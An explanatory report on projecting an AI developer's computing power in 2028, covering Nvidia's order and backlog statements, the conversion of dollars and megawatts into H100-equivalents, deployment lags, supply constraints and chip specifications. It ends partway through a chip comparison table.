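# Projecting an AI laboratory's computing power in 2028 from chip orders and data center construction

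## What is being projected, and in what units

Developers of artificial intelligence train and run their models on specialized chips, which they or their suppliers install by the tens of thousands in data centers. The amount of computing power, or "compute", a company has limits how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. No large developer publishes a full account of the compute it has or expects to have in two years, but companies do release narrower figures. Chip makers report sales and orders in dollars, cloud companies announce campuses in gigawatts with opening dates, and laboratories occasionally disclose their year-end electrical capacity.

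This report uses statements about chip orders and data center construction to project how much computing power one large AI developer will have in 2028, and how large a training run it could carry out. The developer could be OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. A single research organization, Epoch AI, compiles much of the public evidence in its open databases of chip sales and data centers. Its estimates come with error ranges, but a mistake in its methods would affect many outside projections at once.

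### Operations, chips and watts

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. The total computation used in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a data center in FLOP/s. The two units are easy to mix up because many writers abbreviate FLOP/s as "FLOPS".

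Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of what the large chip designers have shipped, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion) and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. In an 8-bit operation, each number takes up eight bits of memory, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because it understands that large laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference (running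 models for users). The measure is based on specification sheets, and real performance can differ from it for several reasons.

Data center capacity is measured in watts. IT power is the peak electrical power of the computing equipment, and facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the site's peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Across the 99 sites that Epoch AI covered in late November 2026, IT power was 15.7 GW and facility power was 20.4 GW, a ratio of 1.3. So if a company announces "one gigawatt" without saying which it means, the amount of computing equipment is uncertain by roughly 30%. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

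Watts are also a poor measure of computing power when the chips differ. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has only 824 MW but 1,019,000 H100e, because its chips do more computation per watt. Computing capacity also grows faster than power as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the single-site record doubles every ten months in power and every seven months in computing capacity.

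### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People use "AI compute in 2028" to mean four different things. The values below are for late 2025, except the one for the training run, which is from earlier that year.

| Quantity | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| World chip stock | H100e | About 20 million sold, of which 12–16 million running |
| One laboratory's fleet | H100e | About 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
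| Largest single site | H100e, or MW of IT power | About 0.47 million (New Carlisle) |
| Training compute of one run | FLOP | About 5e26 (Grok 4, the largest known) |

The figures for the stock and the fleet come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figure for the site comes from Epoch AI's history of record data centers, and the figure for the run comes from its research summary. Grok 4 is a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI.

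The quantity to project is a laboratory's fleet, meaning all the working AI chips it owns or rents at a given date for research, training and inference. The fleet is defined by use rather than ownership because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and Google DeepMind has no access to much of the compute its parent owns.

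A single site is smaller than a fleet, and its boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (less than about 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network joins them. The largest site also may not belong to the laboratory being projected. New Carlisle was the largest at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had no chips there. By late November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100e, roughly three times the figure eleven months earlier.

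Training compute is an amount of work, while the other three quantities are speeds, so comparing them requires a length of time. An H100 running at its peak for a day performs about 1.7e20 operations, so Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP come to about 2.9 million H100-days. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that in under two days at peak speed. A real run would take longer, because chips in training reach only part of their peak and most of a fleet is busy with other things, but the arithmetic gives a sense of how far a fleet's capacity can exceed the needs of one run. (Epoch AI has limited data on closed models since early 2025, so larger runs than Grok 4's may well exist.) Runs are sometimes measured by the number of chips they use instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* extrapolated from past runs that the largest run two years later would use around 2.5 million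 H100e. That is also a speed, and converting it to FLOP requires the run's duration.

These quantities have grown at different rates, so confusing them can cause large errors. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world stock about tripled in 2025. Over three years, those rates compound to factors of 125, 64 and 27. Applying the training-run trend to the world's chips would overstate their total computing power at the end of 2028 by more than a factor of four, even if each growth rate were correct.

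### From an order to a training run

The first step is to convert chip makers' sales and orders from money into a number of chips. Chip makers publish their revenue each quarter and sometimes an order backlog, meaning sales booked but not yet delivered. Dividing these sums by the price of a chip gives the number of chips. For Nvidia, Epoch AI works from reported revenue and from press and analyst coverage, then checks the result against Nvidia's disclosures of how many chips it has shipped. Epoch's ranges for chip sales mostly extend about 1.5× in either direction from the central estimate.

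A delivered chip can't be used until it is installed. The best public evidence on this delay comes from cloud companies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months after delivery to start earning money, and by late 2025 it described the delay in weeks. The delay from sale to use can be longer, because a chip maker may book the sale before then, for instance when it ships to a company that assembles servers. The table gives a range because this longer delay is uncertain. If chips start work one quarter after their sale, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million.

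Chips also need a building with power. Evidence about these buildings comes from satellite images, permits and company announcements. Epoch AI often infers a site's IT power from the cooling equipment visible from above, and it reckons that these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. There is less of this evidence for late 2028, because the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes a planned site only once construction has started, so a building that opens in December 2028 may be missing from the ranking, which was last updated in November 2026.

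Chip orders and data center construction can each be used to estimate the world's running computing capacity. Computing requires both chips and powered data centers, so whichever is scarcer sets that capacity. Using both methods helps catch errors, since an estimate from chip sales must be wrong if it exceeds what the data centers could hold.

The next step is to estimate the laboratory's share, because the owner of a site often isn't its user. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic has agreed to rent all of it. The evidence for this step comes from cloud contracts, reported spending on compute, and rare direct disclosures, such as OpenAI's figures for its total electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

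The last step, from the fleet to one training run, has the least evidence to support it. Developers seldom say how many chips a run used or for how long. The size of a data center isn't enough to work out these figures either, because its operator can divide the chips among many jobs and several customers.

### Why "by 2028" needs a date

If capacity doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, during 2028. A projection of ten million H100e "in 2028" therefore means something very different if it refers to January rather than December.

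A doubling time of seven months fits the record reasonably well. The world's total capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and the single-site record happens to have doubled at the same pace since August 2024. Newer data point to slower growth. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This figure covers only new chips, while the 3.3× figure covers all the chips in existence. If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, though, growth in the total must slow to that pace too, because older chips become a smaller and smaller part of it. With a nine-month doubling time, capacity at the start and end of 2028 would differ by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.3, which is still more than the error Epoch AI attaches to its chip counts or its estimates of site power.

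Construction schedules also show why the month chosen for a 2028 projection matters. Of the five largest sites that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2026, ranked by planned size, four had completion dates in 2028. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power, should be finished in the second quarter, so a December projection would include its last buildings but a January one would not. Some of the dates are also uncertain. In the June 2026 schedule, at least four sites, including Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million H100e, reach a new stage on exactly 1 January 2028, which looks more like a rounding of "by 2028" than the day the power comes on.

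Companies' forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI has internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI considers interpreting this as 12 GW by the end of that year, which would make it a forecast for the start of 2028 but not for the rest of the year. A projection for 2028 therefore needs two figures, one for 1 January and one for 31 December.

### The chips, and what became of the X100

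How much computing power a gigawatt can run or a billion dollars can buy in 2028 depends on which chips are on sale by then. Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, came out in late 2022. It was followed by Blackwell, which includes the B100 and B200, and then Rubin.

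Projections written in 2023 and 2024 may also mention an "X100". The name comes from a roadmap in an Nvidia investor presentation, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Roadmap Hints At An Annual GPU Architecture Release Cadence* dates to 1 October 2023. In it, Nvidia said it would release new AI chips every year instead of every two years, with the H200 and B100 in 2024 and the X100 in 2025. A company spokesperson confirmed to the trade publication CRN that X100 was a placeholder (*Nvidia AI Chip Releases Move To ‘One-Year Rhythm’ With H100 Successors*). HotHardware took the "X" to stand for another new architecture.

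Nvidia never sold a chip under that name. The table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists the B300, or Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded Blackwell, for 2025 and the next architecture, Rubin, for 2026. By January 2026 the B300 alone made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Rubin chips had begun to ship by the autumn of 2026, but Nvidia had recorded no revenue from them in the fiscal quarter that ended in July. Nvidia did release something new each year, but any forecast of a new architecture in 2025 was at least a year early.

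Roadmap years are also ambiguous. The Next Platform complains in *Nvidia Draws GPU System Roadmap Out To 2028* that Nvidia does not make clear whether it is dating announcements or shipments. The difference can be large. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 under 2023, while The Next Platform has it shipping in late 2024. A fleet's computing power depends only on shipments, and mostly on recent ones, since chips from the last two years make up a large majority of all the computing power in existence. On 1 January 2028 those would be chips sold in 2026 and 2027, so mainly the B300 and Rubin on the Nvidia side. By 31 December Rubin's share should be a good deal larger, and Feynman, Nvidia's planned next generation, may or may not have shipped in large numbers.

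The main alternatives to Nvidia's chips are Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium. A projection that starts from Nvidia's order book omits both. The resulting error would be modest for OpenAI but large for Anthropic, which rents TPUs and gets much of its compute from Trainium chips at New Carlisle. TPU volumes are growing quickly. Broadcom, Google's partner in making them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100e, double that of the previous quarter's shipments.

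## From announced orders to delivered chips

A chip sale goes through several stages before any chip arrives, and companies make announcements at every stage. Adding up the headlines would count plans, contracts and finished deliveries as if they were the same thing. Nvidia's recent business includes examples of most stages. They come mainly from two of its calls with investors, Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) and Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), and from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), which covers the results of November 2026. (Nvidia's fiscal year runs from about February to January and takes its number from the year in which it ends, so the two calls took place in November 2025 and August 2026.)

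| Stage, from least to most firm | What the parties have settled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | A shared plan | Nvidia and OpenAI's plan for at least 10 GW of data centers, as of November 2025 |
| Option | A right to buy, with no duty to | Closest case: Anthropic's commitment to "up to" 1 GW of Nvidia systems |
| Purchase commitment | A duty to buy, often over several years | Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to its own suppliers |
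| Booked order | Product, quantity and price | Cloud companies' purchase orders for Vera Rubin systems, August 2026 |
| Shipment | The chips have left the seller | First production shipments of Vera Rubin, August 2026 |
| Recognized revenue | The seller has entered the sale in its accounts | Nearly $20 billion from Rubin, August to October 2026 |

In November 2025 Nvidia was still "working toward a definitive agreement" with OpenAI on the 10 GW. By August 2026 Nvidia put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 GW, a figure that still combines contracts with plans. For a projection, the Anthropic deal works like an option, whether or not it legally is one, because "up to" sets a maximum and leaves the minimum unknown. Nvidia also said in August 2026 that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was deploying 2 million more GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its AI chips)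 between then and July 2028, but this plan may or may not be a binding contract.

A booked order is much firmer than an announced one. Tom's Hardware reports that when memory prices rose in 2026, Nvidia absorbed the extra cost on existing purchase orders and delayed its new prices until the next fiscal year. But a booked order still depends on the buyer's ability to pay, and Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business in the following year to come from AI laboratories whose purchases it helps to finance or guarantee. Expected orders sometimes never arrive. In the autumn of 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the H20, a chip it had designed for China, because the large purchase orders it had hoped for "never materialized".

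### Nvidia's backlog statements

Between October 2025 and November 2026, Nvidia gave investors five updates on its future sales. Jensen Huang, the chief executive until November 2026, made the two largest claims.

| Date | Amount | Period | Products | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | $500 billion | To the end of 2026 | Blackwell and Rubin | 20 million dies, 6 million of them already shipped |
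| 19 November 2025 | The same $500 billion, about $150 billion of it shipped by October | Calendar 2025 and 2026 | Blackwell and Rubin | – |
| 16 March 2026 | At least $1 trillion | Calendar 2025 to 2027 | Blackwell and Rubin | – |
| 26 August 2026 | Revenue growth of about 70% | February 2027 to January 2028 | Everything Nvidia sells | 2 million "GPUs" for AWS alone |
| 17 November 2026 | Revenue growth of about 75% | February 2027 to January 2028 | Everything Nvidia sells | – |

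It isn't clear how much of the $500 billion was ever strictly a backlog. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) describes it as orders, while CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) describes it as revenue that Nvidia expected. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the company had "visibility" to the sum, and a few minutes later called it a forecast. It is safest to treat the figure as a sales forecast based largely on orders.

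The number of chips is even easier to misread. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a Blackwell package contains two dies that work as one chip. Nvidia also sells a "superchip", which combines two packages with one of its Grace processors. A superchip can therefore be counted as four GPUs, two or one. Huang's 6 million Blackwell GPUs were dies, as Epoch AI points out, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages. If he counted the 20 million in the same way, they come to 10 million packages. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) relays a comparison between those 20 million units and 4 million of the previous generation, Hopper. On that assumption, the number of packages grew 2.5-fold rather than fivefold, because Hopper chips have one die each.

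In its newer statements, Nvidia seems to count each package as one GPU. In August 2026 it said that a 4.25 GW campus in Ohio would hold about 1.5 million GPUs, and that a gigawatt of Rubin systems could bring it about $40 billion. Together, these figures imply revenue of $113,000 per GPU. A complete Blackwell rack costs roughly $44,000 to $55,000 per package, so $113,000 is already high for a Rubin package and its share of the surrounding equipment. If the 1.5 million were dies, each package would bring in $227,000, which is hard to believe. AWS's 2 million GPUs are probably packages too, but a wrong guess would double or halve the result.

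The $500 billion almost certainly includes networking equipment, the switches and cables that connect chips. From February to October 2025, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, including the older Hopper chips, was $111 billion. Adding networking brings the total to $131 billion, and adding the first $11 billion of Blackwell sales, from the quarter before, brings it to $142 billion. Blackwell chips alone therefore could not have accounted for the $150 billion that Nvidia had shipped by then, and even with networking the figure looks rounded up.

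Huang raised the total to at least $1 trillion in March 2026. Part of the increase came from adding a year, since Nvidia (2026) gives the period as 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's later growth forecasts imply a higher total. On the August call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated that 70% growth meant about $200 billion on top of the $1 trillion, and Huang neither confirmed nor corrected the estimate. It is roughly consistent with data center revenue for fiscal 2026 to 2028, which comes to about $1.27 trillion using Nvidia's forecasts for the quarters without results and assuming data center sales grow by the new figure of 75%. That revenue includes Hopper chips and separately sold processors, so the two totals don't cover exactly the same products. Even so, the $1 trillion figure is out of date as a basis for projecting 2028.

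### Turning dollars into chips

The basic conversion is short:

number of chips = revenue × (1 − networking share) ÷ revenue per chip

In November 2025, $350 billion of the $500 billion remained to be shipped over about 14 months. By then, Nvidia was mostly selling the B300, usually in racks of 72 packages. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns $38,000 to $49,000 per package on these systems, excluding networking, and that networking makes up 15–20% of data center revenue. The next table applies those ranges to the $350 billion. It assumes Rubin cost the same as the B300, since Rubin made up little of the total.

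| Networking share | $38,000 per package | $43,000 | $49,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 9.2 million | 8.1 million | 7.1 million |
| 15% | 7.8 million | 6.9 million | 6.1 million |
| 20% | 7.4 million | 6.5 million | 5.7 million |

Forgetting to subtract networking revenue raises the estimated number of chips by 18–25%, and the choice of chip price changes it by nearly 30%. Huang's own forecast of 14 million more dies, or 7 million packages, is in the middle of the table. If the 14 million had been packages, each would have brought in about $21,000, less than Nvidia earned on an H100. So the dollar and chip figures agree only if "GPU" means a die and the dollars include networking.

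The same calculation is much less reliable for 2027 and 2028 because the price of a chip is changing. Nvidia plans to raise prices for fiscal 2028 to cover higher component costs, but has not said by how much or for which products. It is also selling more equipment with each chip. In August 2026 it estimated its potential revenue per gigawatt at about $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin, a figure that includes processors, networking and a new type of inference chip from its partnership with Groq.

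Nvidia's revenue growth can't be used directly as the growth rate in chips. Suppose for simplicity that Nvidia sold only Blackwell in fiscal 2027, at $25 billion per gigawatt, and only Rubin in fiscal 2028, at $40 billion. Revenue growth of 75% would then mean only 9% more gigawatts of equipment (1.75 × 25 ÷ 40). With the higher Blackwell figure Huang gave in November 2025, about $30 billion per gigawatt, the increase would be 31%. Growth in gigawatts would be higher still if customers bought less than the full set of products, and each gigawatt of Rubin also does more computing than a gigawatt of Blackwell.

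### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Epoch AI performs a more careful version of this conversion for every quarter since 2022. For Nvidia it works as follows.

1. It takes the Compute part of Nvidia's data center revenue, which leaves out most networking, and assumes that 95–99% of this is hardware. The rest is software and cloud services.
2. It divides the revenue among chip models, mostly from remarks on earnings calls. Nvidia said, for example, that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025.
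3. It sets a price range for each model and year from press reports, analysts' estimates and production costs.
4. It divides revenue by price, then spreads the results over calendar quarters, since Nvidia's quarters end about a month later.

The third step requires the most judgment. A rack of 72 GB200 packages sells for about $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per package. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Nvidia's Compute division earns only $33,000 to $42,000 per GB200 package, a range it says it widened in a "somewhat unprincipled" way. It adds 10–20% for the newer GB300.

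The result can be checked against figures Huang disclosed in October 2025. By then Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper packages and 3 million Blackwell packages outside China, while the model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, which rounding can't explain. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. An error of 15% is small for an estimate built from public remarks and leaked prices, but Nvidia had already reported its revenue for the period tested, and a projection for 2028 also depends on a guess about future revenue.

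Google's TPUs require an extra step, because Google doesn't disclose how many it buys. Google designs the chip and pays Broadcom to have it made, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for its fiscal 2025. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, and roughly 90% of the custom processor revenue, or $12 billion, came from Google. To get a price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then divides the total by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60%, and $14,300 at 65%.

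The mix of TPU models affects the number of chips even more than the margin does. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google pays about $4,100 for a TPUv6e and $12,000 for a TPUv7, so $12 billion would buy 2.9 million TPUv6e chips or 1 million TPUv7 chips. Little public information is available on the mix, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. It runs its calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median with a 90% range.

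This method doesn't work for Amazon's Trainium chips, because Amazon designs them for its own data centers and mostly rents them out, so no one pays a market price for them. In January 2026 Epoch AI used the size of the sites that house Trainium2 chips to estimate that there were 2.5 million of them. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had "landed" just over 1.4 million. The estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, even though Epoch AI had satellite images and knew the main customer. Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's figure, though it is unsure whether "landed" means delivered or already running. It left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence, so its total for Amazon may now be somewhat low.

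Projections of Anthropic's compute deserve particular caution because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's data centers and chips. In the one public test of an estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips, the error was several times larger than the error for Nvidia's.

### From sale to first use

Epoch AI estimates that 12–16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. The range depends on the deployment lag, the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI based the low figure on the industry's total sales by the end of June and the high figure on total sales by the end of September, assuming lags of six and three months respectively.

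The effect depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. If the stock multiplies by *g* each year and the lag is *L* years, then

running chips = sold chips ÷ *g*^*L*

With threefold growth, this gives 15 million and 12 million for the end of 2025, close to the figures from actual sales. If growth slows to 2.5-fold, a one-quarter lag would leave 20% of all chips ever sold not yet running, and a two-quarter lag would leave 37%. Slower growth shrinks the gap between chips sold and chips running because a smaller share of the chips is new.

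Evidence on the length of the lag is thin. It consists mainly of the fall in CoreWeave's installation time during 2025 and Nvidia's statement that the largest cloud companies brought their first Rubin systems into production in about a month. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that this was half the time Grace Blackwell required. CoreWeave and Nvidia both have an interest in reporting short times, and the first Rubin systems may have gone to sites that were already prepared. These times also begin at delivery, which can come some time after Nvidia records the sale. One to two quarters from sale to use still seems a reasonable range, and the shorter end has become more plausible.

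The lag determines which sales count in a projection. Chips running on 1 January 2028 will mostly be those sold by June or September 2027, well within the period covered by Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth. Chips running on 31 December 2028 will be those sold by June or September 2028. Nvidia's forecast ends in January 2028, so no forecast covers the last five to eight months of those sales. The AWS deployment runs until July 2028, and Nvidia has published its commitments to suppliers for later years, but there is no sales total for those months.

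### What limits deliveries through 2028

Nvidia says supply, not demand, limits its sales. In August 2026, its customers forecast enough demand to double its sales in the following year, but Nvidia expected sales to grow by 70%, which would meet about 85% of that demand (1.7 ÷ 2.0). It expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of January 2028. Nvidia benefits when investors believe this, so the claim needs some independent support.

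The best evidence for Nvidia's announced orders is what the company has itself agreed to buy. Its commitments for components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that $69 billion of the October total is scheduled for the rest of fiscal 2027, $203 billion for fiscal 2028, $92 billion for fiscal 2029 and $26 billion for later years. These contracts would be very risky for Nvidia if it doubted its orders.

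These numbers also provide a check on the growth forecast. Nvidia's results and outlook put its fiscal 2027 revenue at around $424 billion, so 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion. At the 72–73% gross margin Nvidia expects, those goods would cost $200 billion to $208 billion to produce, a range that includes the $203 billion of purchases it has committed to for that year. The match is probably closer than it should be, because some production costs fall outside the commitments and some of the purchases may go into inventory. But it suggests that Nvidia has already arranged most of the supply it needs through January 2028.

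Commitments for fiscal 2029, which covers most of calendar 2028, total $92 billion. At the same margin, they would support only about $335 billion of sales, less than half the previous year's. This figure reflects how much of 2028's supply was under contract two years ahead. It isn't a forecast of falling sales, because Nvidia will surely sign more contracts before then.

Making an AI chip requires several scarce inputs, and a shortage of any one of them stops production. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the dies on silicon wafers using its most advanced processes. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, has to sit right next to the dies to keep them supplied with data. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory, and the assembly rests on a base called a substrate.

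Memory currently appears to be the component in shortest supply. Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions" in August 2026 and expected prices to rise further the next year, and multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase in its commitments. Expensive memory also reduces how many chips a given budget buys. Epoch AI estimates that the B300's extra memory, about 100 GB more than the B200's, adds $1,500 to its cost at $15 per GB and $6,000 to its price at Nvidia's usual margin. If memory cost twice as much and Nvidia kept its margin, those 100 GB alone would add $12,000 to the price.

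Packaging and substrates also show signs of pressure. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists an agreement of almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, billions more in investment at Amkor's competitor SPIL, and a plan to increase the substrate capacity that Kinsus reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. These investments suggest that Nvidia expects packaging and substrates to limit it unless capacity grows. The evidence on wafers is weaker. When an analyst asked Huang in August which constraint made the difference between 70% and 100% growth, he spoke generally about demand and planning and didn't name a component.

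Like Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs use HBM and TSMC's packaging, and Amazon's Trainium chips also go through TSMC's packaging lines. If Nvidia has reserved a large share of the world's memory through 2028, less may be left for the chips Anthropic relies on. A projection shouldn't combine equally optimistic forecasts for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, because the same supply could not meet all three.

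New chip generations can also be late, but Rubin was on time. In November 2025 Nvidia said that volume production would begin in the second half of 2026, and shipments started in August. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter, which Nvidia calls the fastest start in its history. It was the fastest in dollars, but Rubin made up 19% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported, whereas Blackwell reached about a third in its first quarter of large sales. Blackwell went from first shipments in late 2024 to a majority of sales by mid-2025, and a similar pace would give Rubin the majority in the first half of 2027.

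Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028, according to Kerravala. With a lag of one or two quarters, Feynman would have to sell in large numbers by the summer of 2028 to add much computing power by the end of the year. A first shipment in the autumn would add almost nothing. Most of the Nvidia chips added in 2027 and 2028 will therefore be Rubin and Rubin Ultra. A delay to Rubin Ultra would do less damage than a memory shortage because Nvidia could keep selling Rubin in the meantime, though the delay would reduce total computing power more than the number of chips.

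Export rules have a smaller effect on an American laboratory than on Nvidia's revenue. Chips designed for China made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while it could legally export them. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, and by the summer of 2026 licensed sales of the older H200 to China came to less than 1% of data center revenue. Nvidia's growth forecast assumes no data center chip sales to China. If the United States loosened the rules, Nvidia's revenue could exceed the forecast without OpenAI or Anthropic getting any more chips. They might even get fewer, since chips for China would also need memory and packaging.

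## Converting chips and megawatts into computing power

Sales data are usually in chips, and construction announcements are usually in megawatts. A few multiplications and divisions convert either into H100-equivalents, but the result can easily be wrong by a factor of two, because each chip has several published speeds and each site has more than one power figure.

### The formulas

The formulas below come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data center database. For a known number of chips,

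H100e = chips × speed per chip ÷ 1.979e15

where the speed is the chip's peak 8-bit speed in FLOP/s, and 1.979e15 is the same figure for an H100. A chip here means one package, whether it contains one die or two. The power those chips need is

IT power = chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per chip is the peak power of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes a share of the power used by the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead is the power of all the site's computing equipment divided by that of the AI servers alone. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 rack.

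Often only the power of the chip itself is public. Epoch AI has a combined factor of 1.74 for such cases, which covers both the rest of the server and the IT overhead:

IT power = chips × chip power × 1.74

Reversing the steps converts an announced site's facility power into computing power. Dividing facility power by peak PUE gives IT power. Dividing IT power by the IT power per chip gives the number of chips, which the first formula converts into H100e.

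Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. Companies usually report PUE as an annual average, which is lower (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), but a site needs enough capacity for hot days, when cooling uses the most power.

If a site's chips and power are both unknown, Epoch AI starts from the cooling equipment in satellite images:

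IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The calculation needs a cooling overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and used its model to estimate their capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

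### Number formats, sparsity and the chip table

Halving the bits per number usually doubles a chip's speed. For example, an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Newer chips also support 4-bit numbers.

Many chips also have a peak speed "with sparsity". If enough of the numbers in a calculation are zeros, arranged in a suitable pattern, the chip can skip those multiplications. On Nvidia's chips, this usually doubles the peak speed. As far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs don't use sparsity, so it calculates H100e from the speed without it, called the dense speed.

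The 8-bit speed also has to be the one for floating-point numbers (FP8), not integers (INT8). An H100 runs both at the same speed, but Nvidia's GB300 rack, which contains B300 chips, is 30 times slower with INT8 than with FP8, and Rubin's INT8 speed is 70 times slower than its FP8 speed.

The speeds in the table come from Nvidia's specifications for the H100, B200, GB200 and Rubin, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* and earlier documentation for Trainium2. Sparse figures are halved. One PFLOP/s is 1e15 FLOP/s.

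The power figures are less reliable:

- Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 W, and the server vendor Exxact lists the B200 at 1,000 W.
- Exxact also lists 2,700 W for a GB200 superchip. That leaves 1,200 W for each of its two AI chips if the Grace processor takes 300 W.
- The 1,400 W for the B300 comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and the roughly 500 W for Trainium2 from an earlier analysis by SemiAnalysis.
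- For Rubin, Nvidia assumed 1,800 W in a June 2026 data sheet when it compared a four-chip version with older hardware.
- The chip analysis site XPU.pub inferred about 1,000 W for the TPUv7 from Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 MW.

| Chip | 16-bit PFLOP/s | 8-bit PFLOP/s | Chip power (W) | H100e per chip | Million H100e per GW of IT power | Million H100e per GW of facility power |
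|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 700 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 2.27 | 1.31 | 0.93 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1,200 | 2.53 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| B300 (in a GB300 rack) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1,400 | 2.53 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
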